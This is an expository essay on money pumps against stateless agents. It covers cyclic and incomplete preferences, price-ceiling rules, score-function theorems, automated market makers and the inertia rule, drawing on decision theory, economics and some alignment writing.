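# Fixed trading rules and advance commitments as defenses against money pumps for agents without memory

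## Money pumps and traders that keep no record

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the trader, that returns the trader to the starting point with less money. Philosophers and economists use money pumps in decision theory, the study of rational choice, to test preferences. They argue that something is wrong with preferences that let an outsider take someone's money through such trades. Most of this literature is about traders who can remember earlier trades. A stateless agent responds only to what it sees now, so it can't notice that it has bought the same thing before. It can, however, follow a rule that somebody fixed before trading began. The questions are whether such a rule can block every money pump, and how many good trades the agent loses by following it.

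Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave the first known example of a money pump and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it, because the prestige outweighs $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. A department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move to full professor, then offers to make him an assistant professor again, since he prefers that. The name "money pump" came ten years later; Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces it to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

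Davidson and colleagues treated preferences as dispositions that last over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them. They thought this more plausible than the view that Mr. S. changes his mind between offers and makes each choice from a ranking that is sensible at that moment. That view is also a weak defense of an agent that follows a fixed rule, since the rule gives the same answer to the same offer every time.

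### The three-item loop

Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences, strictly preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. However much cash it has, it would pay more than a dollar to swap any of these items for the one it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and an exploiter offers it one swap at a time.

| Swap | Agent gives | Agent gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | B | $9 |
| 2 | B and $1 | C | $8 |
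| 3 | C and $1 | A | $7 |

The agent has A again and is $3 poorer. Since it sees the same holding and offer as at the start, it will repeat the trades until its cash runs out.

The payments require a small assumption, which Gustafsson makes explicit, that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, perhaps a tiny one, and would pay something for it. Without this assumption, the agent could trade in a cycle without losing money.

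Cyclic preferences can arise from a simple rule. Suppose an agent compares three items in pairs on three criteria and prefers whichever item wins on at least two. If the criteria rank the items C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B, from best to worst, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, which is the cycle above. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which ninety-nine criteria favor each step of the cycle.

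### Gaps are not indifference

The second kind of pump needs no cycle. X ≿ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, is indifferent when both hold, and has a preferential gap (X ∥ Y) when neither holds. Preferences with gaps are called incomplete. A+ is option A with a little money added, and A− is option A with a little money taken away.

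These definitions make gaps and indifference hard to tell apart, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and will presumably pick somehow. Slightly improving one option reveals the difference. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* illustrates this with two pairs of prizes. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an extra bill. An agent may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but if adding a dollar to the egg doesn't create one, the agent has a gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses the same small-improvement test with bundles of apples and oranges.

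The test is not fully reliable. Someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. The small improvement from one lump to three then fails to break the tie with the two-lump cup, even though there is no gap, only indifference that does not carry over from pair to pair. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study the conditions under which such tests do reveal incompleteness. Gustafsson more or less settles the matter by definition, counting something as a gap only if it survives some small worsening of one of the options. From here on, a preferential gap likewise means having no preference between two options and still having none when one of them gets slightly better or worse.

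Thornley credits the following money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent holds A and has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−. An exploiter offers B for A, and the agent accepts because it has no objection to the trade. The exploiter then offers A− for B, and the agent accepts for the same reason. It now holds A−, although it could have kept A.

This pump does not work on an indifferent agent with transitive preferences. If the agent is indifferent between A and B and prefers A to A−, it also prefers B to A− and refuses the second swap. The pump works only because, when the agent has a gap between A and B, preferring A to A− does not imply preferring B to A−.

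Suppose the agent would give up the album for the egg plus $50, or the egg for the album plus $50, but has no preference when the difference is smaller. It may then pay $49 to swap the egg for the album and another $49 to swap back, losing $98 in one round trip. The second trip looks the same to the agent as the first, because in each swap it compares two options that are $49 apart and never compares the egg it has now with the egg it had before.

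### Steps the preferences require and steps they allow

A pump is forcing when the trader's preferences require it to accept every offer. It is non-forcing when the preferences allow every step but at least one is optional. Gustafsson credits the distinction to earlier work with Nicolas Espinoza. The three-item loop is forcing for a trader that treats each offer as if it were the last. Chang's pump is non-forcing because the agent could have kept A or stopped at B without acting against any preference.

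A trader with foresight can escape this loop. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020), the trader knows all the offers in advance, and the loop charges money only at the last swap. The trader reasons backward. If it held C, it would accept A−, which it prefers to C. Taking C at the second offer therefore means ending with A−, and it prefers B to A−. So it accepts the first swap, turns down the second and keeps B, which it prefers to the A it started with. The exploiter can still succeed by rearranging the offers. While the trader holds A, the exploiter offers A−, then C, then B, and any acceptance ends the trading. At the last offer, the trader would take B over A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between C and B, and it would take C. That makes the first offer in effect a choice between A− and C, so the trader takes A− and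 has paid to keep A.

A shortsighted stateless agent loses nothing in this second trap. Holding A, it rejects A− because A is plainly better, rejects C because it prefers A to C, and accepts B. Foresighted and shortsighted agents are vulnerable to different pumps, so a defense that works for one may not protect the other.

Gustafsson concedes that Chang's pump, which targets preference gaps, is a poor way of making money, because the agent might stop at B, and then the exploiter has merely traded B for A. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a more elaborate version that does force a loss. The trader is offered A−, then an even worse version of A, then B, then B−, and a trader who looks ahead and plays safe takes A− at once. The argument needs ten assumptions, including that the trader plans backward. An agent that merely compares A− with A declines the first offer.

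Preference gaps are dangerous for a stateless agent. Gustafsson's exploiter runs a risk because a refusal ends the dealing, but a stateless agent does not remember refusing, so the exploiter can ask again. If the agent flips a fair coin whenever it has no preference, the exploiter needs four offers on average to take each dollar, two for each of the two swaps, and so about 400 offers to take $100. If the agent's rule is to accept both swaps, it will accept them every time, even though its preferences only permit them. The agent's preferences determine whether a pump is forcing, but they may leave open many of the responses that determine whether a stateless agent loses money.

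### What the agent can see

A stateless agent's vulnerability to money pumps depends heavily on how much it can see. The simplest version sees only the current offer, say "B, for one dollar and whatever you have now." If it accepts that offer once, it will accept it again when it already has B, and pay a dollar to swap B for B. Repeating one offer is therefore enough to pump it, and it is safe only if it never pays for anything.

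"Stateless agent" without qualification means the ordinary version, which sees the offer and its current holding. It can distinguish trading A and a dollar for B from trading B and a dollar for B, which is enough to avoid the most obvious losses. It is still vulnerable to the loop and the gap pump.

A third version of the agent also sees its cash balance. It can tell holding A with $10 from holding A with $7, so a rule such as "pay for nothing once cash falls below $8" limits its losses. The rule is more a budget than a defense, because the agent cannot tell from its balance what the money bought or whether it has lost $3 or started with $7. If it earns $3 between rounds, its balance returns to $10 and the pump runs again.

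An agent's current holding, like its cash, can serve as a record of its past trades. In the gap pump, if whoever writes the rule knows that the agent starts with A, they can infer that an agent holding B has given up A. The rule can then be to accept B in exchange for A, but never A− in exchange for B. An agent following this rule behaves as if it remembered its earlier trade.

The agent's current holding is only a partial record of its past trades, though. Suppose it holds B, and it got B by giving up either A or A minus $10. The exploiter now offers it A minus $5, which is worse than what it gave up in the first history but better than what it gave up in the second. A trader with memory could refuse in the first case and accept in the second. The stateless agent sees the same holding and the same offer in both cases, so it has to respond the same way.

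### Do the arguments assume that nobody remembers?

Gustafsson's case against cyclic and incomplete preferences relies on Decision-Tree Separability, a principle that goes back to Edward McClennen. A decision tree is a diagram of every offer and every possible reply. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree cannot depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. In Chang's pump, an agent that holds B has already lost the chance to keep A. Gustafsson regards that lost chance as a sunk cost, so taking A− over B cannot be irrational at that point, even if the whole series of trades looks silly.

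In the LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a reader takes this to mean that agents have no memory. The reader asks why anyone should find the arguments convincing when an agent could look at the whole decision tree, pick an ending in which the exploiter has gained nothing, and stick to it. One commenter agrees that the setting is unrealistic and points out that the standard axioms of utility theory have no notion of past or future. Another defends the memoryless trader as a toy problem that still brings out the main issue.

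Decision-Tree Separability concerns what counts as a reason, so a trader can remember A perfectly well and still obey the principle by judging A irrelevant. Reading it as a condition on memory is understandable, because if two traders obey it, the same options are rational for both at every point, even if one remembers everything and the other nothing. An agent with no memory can also violate the principle if someone looked at the whole tree on its behalf beforehand, which matters more here. Suppose a stateless agent has cyclic preferences, and its designer foresaw the loop and wrote in the rule "never pay to go from C to A." When the agent holds C, it turns down a swap that it prefers, and the only justification for refusing lies in earlier swaps that it can neither reach nor recall.

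Gustafsson would call that refusal irrational because the agent chooses against its own preference at the moment of choice. He says the same of resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and later following it because one adopted it. The objection is weaker when the agent has a preferential gap between A− and B, since refusing A− while holding B then goes against no preference. This leaves room for Thornley's Caprice Rule, which requires memory because it forbids settling on anything strictly worse than an option the agent turned down earlier.

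Rabinowicz separates the claim that an exploiter can pump an agent with cyclic preferences from the claim that this shows the preferences to be irrational. He accepts the first, even for traders with foresight, but doubts that the second follows from it. For a stateless agent the first claim is more pressing, and a trading rule can stop the pump whether or not each refusal is philosophically justified.

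### Two standards

A defense has to meet two standards. The first is that the agent never completes a money pump, meaning that no series of offers, whatever its length or order, returns it to something it held before with less money. The standard covers every order because the exploiter may know the agent's trading rule and the agent will not recognize the exploiter. It also covers a single offer, so an agent that pays a dollar to keep A fails.

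The second standard is that the agent forgoes as little as possible. A forgone option is an outcome that the agent could have reached and its preferences permitted, but that its defense excludes. An agent that refuses every offer fully meets the first standard but does very badly on the second, since it keeps A forever even when it could swap it for B, which it strictly prefers, for a dollar. With cyclic preferences, some loss of this kind is unavoidable. An agent that accepts all three one-dollar swaps ends up with its original item and three dollars poorer, so its rule must refuse at least one swap that it strictly prefers to make, and its preferences don't determine which one.

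## Which fixed acceptance rules cannot be pumped

To avoid being pumped, an agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse at least one swap it would like to make. Writing the acceptance rule as a list of price ceilings helps show which refusals are enough. For any two holdings x and y, let c(x,y) be the most the agent will ever pay to swap x for y. If c(A,B) is $1, an agent holding A accepts B at any price up to a dollar. A negative ceiling means the agent wants to be paid, so with c(C,A) = −$2 it gives up C for A only if it gets at least $2. A ceiling of minus infinity means it refuses at any price. The agent needs no memory to follow such a list.

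A closed chain is a series of swaps that ends with the holding it began with, such as A to B to C to A. An exploiter who knows the list can charge the full ceiling at each step but no more, so the most anyone can take in one trip around the chain is the sum of its ceilings. A money pump therefore exists exactly when the ceilings in some closed chain add up to more than zero. The chain can have a single step, where the agent pays to swap A for A, or two steps, as in the $49 swaps between the egg and the album.

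So far, the ceilings only restate the definition of a pump. Ten holdings have more than 1.1 million closed chains that visit no holding twice, so checking the chains one by one soon becomes tedious, but there is a much shorter test.

### The score-function theorem

Suppose there are finitely many holdings. The ceilings around every closed chain sum to zero or less exactly when there is a score function u, which gives each holding a number of dollars, such that

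c(x,y) ≤ u(y) − u(x) for all holdings x and y.

One direction takes a line of arithmetic. If such scores exist, the ceilings on the chain A to B to C to A sum to at most

[u(B) − u(A)] + [u(C) − u(B)] + [u(A) − u(C)] = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same cancellation works for a closed chain of any length.

For the other direction, suppose that no closed chain has a positive sum. Let the score u(y) be the largest total of ceilings over all chains that end at y, including the empty chain, whose total is zero. This largest total exists because a chain that visits the same holding twice contains a closed chain, and removing that closed chain, whose sum is at most zero, cannot lower the total. So only chains that visit each holding at most once matter, and there are finitely many of those.

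Take any x and y. Start with the best chain ending at x, whose total is u(x), and add the swap from x to y. The result is a chain ending at y with total u(x) + c(x,y). Since u(y) is the largest total of any chain ending at y, u(y) ≥ u(x) + c(x,y), which completes the proof.

The inequality means that the agent's cash plus the score of whatever it holds never falls in a trade the rule accepts. An agent that returns to an earlier holding has the same score as before, so it must have at least as much cash as it had then.

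For example, let c(A,B) = $1, c(B,C) = $1 and c(A,C) = $5, and let the agent refuse all other trades. The best chain ending at A is the empty one, the best ending at B totals $1, and the best ending at C is the direct swap for $5. The scores are 0, 1 and 5, so the rule is safe. Now suppose the agent also becomes willing to trade C for B if it receives $1, and B for A if it receives $1. Its preferences have no cycle, since it ranks C above B and B above A. But an exploiter can sell it C for $5, pay it $1 to go back to B and another $1 to go back to A, and keep $3 each time around. Acyclic preferences are therefore not enough to make a rule safe, because the prices must also be consistent with one another.

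### The most the agent can lose

The same cancellation limits the agent's spending even when it doesn't end where it started. If it begins with x and ends with y, it has paid at most u(y) − u(x) in total, however many trades it made. So it can never lose more cash than the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which is $5 in the safe version of the example above.

This limit is exact for the scores constructed in the proof. The highest score is the total of an actual chain, and the exploiter can lead the agent along it. The lowest score is always zero, because the first holding on a best chain must score zero (otherwise a longer chain would have a higher total). Other score functions may fit the same ceilings but have a wider range, which gives a looser limit.

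The limit applies only to cash. If the scores don't match what the agent cares about, it may pay $5 and end up with something it likes less than what it had.

Designers of prediction markets face a similar limit. In these markets people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, and an automated trader often stands ready to sell them. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a trader pays the change in a fixed cost function caused by the trade. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) shows that the automated trader's worst loss is at most the range of a companion function derived from the cost function. According to *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023), a market maker that offers more liquidity, meaning that people can trade more around a given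 price, also has a higher worst-case loss. Similarly, raising a stateless agent's ceilings can force its scores further apart.

### Older forms of the theorem

Several fields have their own version of this old theorem. In graph theory, each possible swap from x to y is an arrow with weight −c(x,y), and a pump is a negative cycle, a loop of arrows whose weights sum to less than zero. Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths*, prove that a finite graph has a "potential function", which is the score function with its sign reversed, exactly when it has no negative cycle. Their proof uses the lightest path ending at each point, where the proof above uses the largest total. They also note that standard shortest-path methods such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm either find the lightest paths or detect a negative cycle. For ten holdings, this takes about a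 thousand additions instead of a search through a million chains.

Economists reached the same condition by asking what a person's purchases reveal about them. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, start with a consumer who buys one unit of good A and two of good B when A costs $1 and B costs $2, and later buys two of A and one of B when A costs $2 and B costs $1. The consumer spends $5 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $4. An arbitrageur who sells the consumer each bundle and buys the other one at the same prices makes $1 each time and ends up with no change in stock. A record of purchases allows no such profit exactly when it satisfies cyclical monotonicity, which requires that reassigning the bundles among the dates could not have lowered their total cost. This holds exactly when the purchases maximize some utility from goods minus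 the money spent, so utility here corresponds to the score function.

Lanier and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs can take as much per period as one who foresees the whole sequence. An agent therefore gains no long-run protection if its exploiter knows these frequencies but not what comes next.

Afriat's theorem (1967) is the best-known related result, but its condition is weaker. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a finite record of purchases could come from someone maximizing some increasing utility function exactly when it has no cycle in which each bundle was affordable when the consumer bought the one before it, and at least one was strictly cheaper than the bundle bought. This condition restricts the order of preferences but not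 what a dollar is worth on each date.

A shopper who buys one apple on a day when apples cost $1 and two on a later day when they cost $2 each passes Afriat's test. Two apples cost more than the shopper spent on the first day, so the record contains only one comparison and no cycle. But an arbitrageur can buy two apples on the first day and one on the second for $4, sell the shopper one on the first day and two on the second for $5, and keep $1. The shopper may have just been paid on the second day and valued a dollar less then. Afriat's theorem allows for this by giving each observation its own multiplier for the value of money. A fixed list of ceilings has no such multiplier, and ruling out pumps requires a dollar to count the same in every trade.

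*A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 65 students chose among data-entry contracts with different pay. Of these students, 77 percent chose consistently with some ordinary utility function, and 86 percent of those also passed the stricter test, which requires a constant value of money. The paper's proof assigns utilities by shortest walks through a graph, much as above.

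Mathematicians call this condition cyclic monotonicity. Rockafellar introduced it in 1966 to describe the slopes of convex functions. *60 years of cyclic monotonicity* (De Pascale, Kausamo and Wyczesany, 2023) surveys later work, including a version by Rochet and Rüschendorf that needs neither convexity nor a finite set of options, but does need every price to be finite. With infinitely many options, a rule that rejects some trades at any price can have no pump and still have no score function.

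With an unlimited menu, the absence of pumps protects a stateless agent less than a score function does. Suppose the agent holds A, and there are endless intermediate items M1, M2, M3 and so on. It will pay up to $1 to swap A for M1, $2 for M2, $3 for M3 and so on, and it will swap any of them for B at no charge. It refuses all other trades. No pump exists, because the agent can never return to a previous holding, but an exploiter can still take as much as it likes in a single one-way trip. No score function u fits these trades, because u(B) − u(A) would have to be at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on without end. De Pascale and colleagues give the condition that repairs the theorem, path-boundedness, which requires that for any two points, a single limit applies to the totals along all paths between them.

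### What it costs to break a cycle

In the three-item loop, the agent would pay a dollar for each swap. If its rule accepts A to B and B to C at a dollar each, then u(C) must exceed u(A) by at least 2, so the ceiling on C to A can be at most −$2. The agent can then trade C for A only when someone pays it at least $2, even though it prefers A to C.

| Rule | A to B | B to C | C to A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
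| Follow every preference | $1 | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| Pay for two swaps | $1 | $1 | −$2 | $0 |
| Pay half as much for two swaps | $0.50 | $0.50 | −$1 | $0 |
| Swap only for free | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last three rules are all safe. An agent that swaps only for free can go around the loop forever without paying. Each of the three rules lowers the ceilings by $3 in total, exactly what the exploiter could have taken in one trip. In general, the smallest total reduction that makes a rule safe equals the most that an exploiter could extract by using each swap at most once. This equality has the same form as a result of Lanier and colleagues, who show that the total money an arbitrageur can pump from a consumer equals the smallest amount of utility that the consumer can have wasted. Finding the smallest reduction is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly even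 with thousands of holdings.

The problem gets much harder if the designer wants to keep some swaps at full price and refuse the others. Any set of accepted swaps that contains no loop is safe, whatever the prices, but a set that contains a loop of swaps the agent pays for can be pumped. The designer must therefore find the cheapest set of swaps to refuse that leaves no loop, which computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem. The yes-or-no version, whether refusing a given number of swaps is enough, is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. No known method solves all large cases in reasonable time, and the problem stays hard even when the agent has a strict preference between every two items.

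Choosing which swaps to refuse is hard when loops share swaps. Suppose an agent likes to swap A for B, B for either C or D, and either of those for A. Refusing to swap A for B breaks both loops. If that swap is worth $3 to the agent and the others $2 each, refusing it is the cheapest fix, since breaking the loops separately would cost $4. If it is worth $5, the designer should instead refuse one of the other swaps in each loop. A dozen items have about 479 million possible orderings, which a computer can search. For hundreds of items, a designer will usually have to settle for a good solution without knowing whether it is the best.

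Counting refusals can also make a defense look less strict than it is. In Rabinowicz's loop of a hundred options, refusing one of the hundred swaps is enough to stop the pump. But if the agent pays a dollar for each of the other ninety-nine, it must demand $99 for the last swap to avoid a loss, although ninety-nine of its hundred criteria favor that swap.

### The least restrictive safe rules are rankings

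A safe rule is least restrictive if no other safe rule accepts everything it accepts and more. The least restrictive safe rules are exactly those whose ceiling for every pair equals the difference in score, c(x,y) = u(y) − u(x).

A safe rule is least restrictive exactly when its ceilings equal the differences u(y) − u(x) for some score function u. Take any safe rule and one of its score functions u. Raising every ceiling to u(y) − u(x) keeps the rule safe and still allows every trade it allowed before, so a rule with any lower ceiling was not least restrictive. Conversely, suppose the ceilings already equal these differences and the designer raises c(x,y) by a cent. The ceilings for trading x for y and back now sum to one cent, which a trader can take from the agent on each cycle.

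An agent with a least restrictive rule therefore acts as if it had a complete ranking with a dollar value for each holding. Two holdings may tie, but adding a cent to either one breaks the tie, so the agent's behavior shows no preferential gaps. A rule that allows a gap has to reject some safe trades. For example, if the agent swaps the egg for the album, or the album for the egg, only when it gets $50, its two ceilings sum to −$100. The agent is then safe by a wide margin and keeps its gap, but it trades less.

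Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any strict ordering that is transitive and has no cycles, even an incomplete one, extends to a complete ranking. Kotaro Suzumura later showed that a weaker condition than transitivity is enough. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) states this necessary and sufficient condition for a complete and transitive extension, which is that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

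Bradley describes a teacher who knows students' marks in mathematics and English only as ranges. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at mathematics and their English ranges overlap. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally, since each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. The ordering is not transitive, but it satisfies Suzumura's condition, and Bradley thinks the teacher is not rationally required to rank Ann above Carol.

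The prices an agent accepts for some swaps limit what it can accept for others without being pumped. Suppose an agent swaps "Bob" and "Carol" for free in either direction and pays a dollar to go from "Bob" to "Ann". If it also gave up "Ann" for "Carol" for less than a dollar, it would lose money going from "Ann" to "Carol" to "Bob" and back to "Ann". Its ceiling on the first swap can therefore be no higher than −$1, which means it must receive at least a dollar, however it compares "Ann" and "Carol". It can still set a ceiling of $0 on the swap from "Carol" to "Ann".

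Suzumura's condition protects a shortsighted agent only from forcing money pumps, although Bradley, following Bossert and Suzumura, says that preferences satisfying it are not vulnerable to money pumps. As the AI alignment post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains, such an agent may still end up in a non-forcing pump. The post's remedy is for the agent to look ahead and compare whole plans, which a stateless agent can't do.

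Ruth Chang's pump shows that consistent preferences don't guarantee a safe trading rule. Its preferences satisfy Suzumura's condition, since the only strict one is for A over A−. But if A− is A minus a dollar, an agent that accepts every swap it has no objection to has c(A,B) = $0 and c(B,A) = $1, which sum to a dollar. There are three ways to rank B that fit the agent's preferences.

- If B ranks at or above A, the agent can trade A for B but not B for A−.
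- If B ranks at or below A−, it can trade B for A− but not A for B.
- If B falls strictly between them, it must refuse both trades.

Each of these rules stops the pump, and the agent's preferences give no reason to choose one over another. Each rule makes the agent give up different trades, so how a designer might choose among them is a separate problem.

*All AMMs are CFMMs. All DeFi markets have invariants* (Lee, 2023) proves a more general theorem that covers agents whose ceilings depend on how much cash they have. Lee describes a market by its possible states and by which states a single transaction can reach from each of them. Under mild conditions, a market has an increasing invariant if and only if no series of transactions can lead to a strictly worse state. An increasing invariant is a function that is higher for better states, never falls in a transaction, and stays level only when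 the transaction can be reversed. For an agent with fixed ceilings, score plus cash meets most of these requirements. If the agent pays more when it has more cash, the function must combine holding and cash in some other way but still rise with cash. Lee also proves that the invariant is essentially unique if and only if, for any two states, trading can lead from at least one to the other. An agent that refuses many trades because of preferential gaps does not meet this condition, so several rankings can fit its behavior.

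### A pool of apples and coins

Some of the most heavily used trading programs follow a score function almost exactly. These programs, called automated market makers, hold a stock of two assets and trade with anyone according to a formula. The best-known formula is the constant product, which keeps the quantity of one asset times the quantity of the other the same. Uniswap v2, an exchange on the Ethereum blockchain, uses this formula with a small fee.

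Suppose a pool holds 100 apples and 100 coins, charges no fee, and keeps the product of the two amounts at 10,000. A trader who buys 20 apples leaves the pool with 80, so it must then hold 10,000 / 80 = 125 coins. The trader pays 25 coins, or 1.25 per apple. The pool's price for a very small further purchase rises from 1 to 125 / 80 = 1.5625 coins per apple. If the trader sells the 20 apples back, the pool pays out 25 coins and returns to its starting amounts, so neither side gains anything.

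The pool's holding is its number of apples, a, and its score function is u(a) = −10,000 / a. Going from 100 apples to 80 changes the score from −100 to −125, so the pool must get at least 25 coins for the 20 apples. All its ceilings equal differences in score, which makes it a least restrictive safe rule. The loss limit also applies, because however many apples traders sell to the pool, its score can rise from −100 only toward zero, so it can never pay out more than its 100 coins. In the worst case, apples become worthless and the pool ends up with a huge number of them and almost no money, even though it has never been pumped.

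The literature on these markets calls this property path independence. *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books* (2023) gives it as an equation for a related type of market. Buying two bundles one after the other costs the same as buying them together, so a round trip makes no profit. *Improved Price Oracles* (2020) defines it for pools like the one above and shows that its standard examples have the property when there is no fee.

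With a fee, a rule can be safe without being path independent. Suppose the pool charges a fee of 0.3 percent of whatever the trader puts in and keeps the fee in its stock. The 20 apples now cost about 25.075 coins if bought at once and about 25.079 if bought in two lots of ten, because the fee from the first lot has already made the pool slightly larger. Voronin, Vlasov and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *Characterizing Path-Independent Fees* because it makes the risk to those who supply the pool's assets harder to assess. A trader who buys 20 apples at once and sells them back loses about 0.12 coins, which stay in the pool. The product of the two stocks rises with every trade, and Lee uses it as the invariant for this case. A rule is safe as long as the inequality between ceilings and scores holds, and path independence is the special case in which the two are equal.

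Suppose the price of apples elsewhere jumps from 1 coin to 1.5625. The pool's price doesn't respond, because its rule depends only on its own stock. An arbitrageur buys 20 apples from the pool for 25 coins and sells them elsewhere for 31.25, a profit of 6.25. The pool now holds 80 apples and 125 coins, worth 250 coins at the new price. Its original 100 apples and 100 coins would have been worth 256.25, so the pool followed its rule and still ended up 6.25 coins worse off than if it had not traded.

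Suppose the outside price then falls back to 1. Another arbitrageur buys 20 apples elsewhere for 20 coins and sells them to the pool for 25, so the pool again has 100 apples and 100 coins. People who supply such pools often call their losses "impermanent" for this reason. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, argue that this is misleading. They compare the pool with a trader who buys and sells the same numbers of apples at outside prices. That trader would have sold 20 apples for 31.25 coins and bought them back for 20, ending with 100 apples and 111.25 coins. The difference of 11.25 coins is the pool's loss-versus-rebalancing, and it equals the two arbitrageurs' combined profit. Compared with doing nothing, the pool lost 6.25 coins after the first price move, the same as by this measure, but nothing after the second.

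When prices move continuously, Milionis and colleagues find that the loss builds up at a rate of

½ σ² P² |x′(P)|,

where P is the outside price, σ is its volatility, meaning the typical size of its proportional changes, and x′(P) is how quickly the pool's stock of apples changes as the price moves. For the constant-product pool, this works out to σ²/8 of the pool's value per unit of time. If the price typically moves by 5 percent a day, the pool loses about 0.03 percent of its value a day, or roughly 11 percent over a year. Fees from ordinary traders may or may not make up for it.

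## Trading only for a strict improvement

A designer who doesn't want to write out price ceilings can use the inertia rule instead, under which the agent accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers the offered option to its current holding. The price counts as part of the option, so an agent with A and $10 that is offered B in exchange for A and $1 accepts only if it strictly prefers B and $9 to A and $10. If it prefers its current holding, is indifferent or has a preferential gap, it declines.

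When an agent has a preferential gap between two options, it is free to swap one for the other or keep what it has. Chang's pump works on agents that swap in such cases, and the inertia rule forbids those swaps.

### From Knight's uncertainty to a committee with vetoes

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. To make this distinction precise, Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the axiom that preferences are complete from Leonard Savage's theory of choice. Bewley then added an inertia assumption, which says that the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. The central problem of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make this assumption exact and defend its rationality.

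Bewley's agent considers every probability it can't rule out, and strictly prefers one gamble to another only if the first does better under all of them. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and the agent can say only that the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 percent. If it cares about average winnings, it buys the ticket only for less than $40 and sells it only for more than $60. At prices in between, it doesn't trade. Nobody can profit by trading the ticket back and forth with this agent, because each round trip costs the other side more than $20.

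People often hold on to what they have in a similar way, which economists call status quo maintenance. Behavioral economists usually explain it by assuming that a person's preferences change with what the person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several people, so nobody can judge whether a decision made the person better off. Mandler proposes instead that preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and people have no reason to stop. Gerasimou (2015) also explains status quo bias with a single acyclic preference relation that doesn't depend on what the agent owns. When that relation is complete, the model reduces to ordinary rational choice.

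The resulting choices can look irrational. Suppose the agent has a gap between A and B and another between B and A+. It keeps A when offered B, keeps B when offered A+, and trades A for A+. An observer who reads a preference into every choice will see a cycle, with A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A. But two of the three choices are refusals to trade, so nobody can lead the agent around the cycle. Mandler's *The Rationality of Choice* (2025) concludes that people can violate the classical axioms without harm by keeping the status quo unless someone offers them something clearly better. Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016) cites Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) for a related standard, "outcome rationality", which requires only that people's choices don't lower their welfare, and which people with incomplete preferences can satisfy.

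In the AI alignment literature, Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) illustrates the rule with an agent made up of two members, one who wants pepperoni on the pizza and one who wants mushrooms. The agent changes pizzas only if neither member objects.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's score | Mushroom member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

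The committee will trade plain cheese for anything else and either single topping for both. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because one member would lose each time. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options, if preferring A to B and B to C counts as preferring A to C. The minimum number of members is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* similarly says that individuals may require all their conflicting attitudes to agree before they approve a change.

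Wentworth also uses committees for preferences that depend on the past, but a stateless agent can't act on these preferences. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth handles this by splitting New York into two internal states, one for each route. An agent that sees only "New York" has to make the same choice whichever route it took.

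### Why the holding is enough

To apply the rule, the agent checks whether it strictly prefers the offer to its current holding. It needs no information from earlier rounds, and it doesn't need to see its cash balance if the balance doesn't affect which swaps it prefers. The most limited stateless agent, which sees only the offer, can't apply the rule because it has nothing to compare the offer with.

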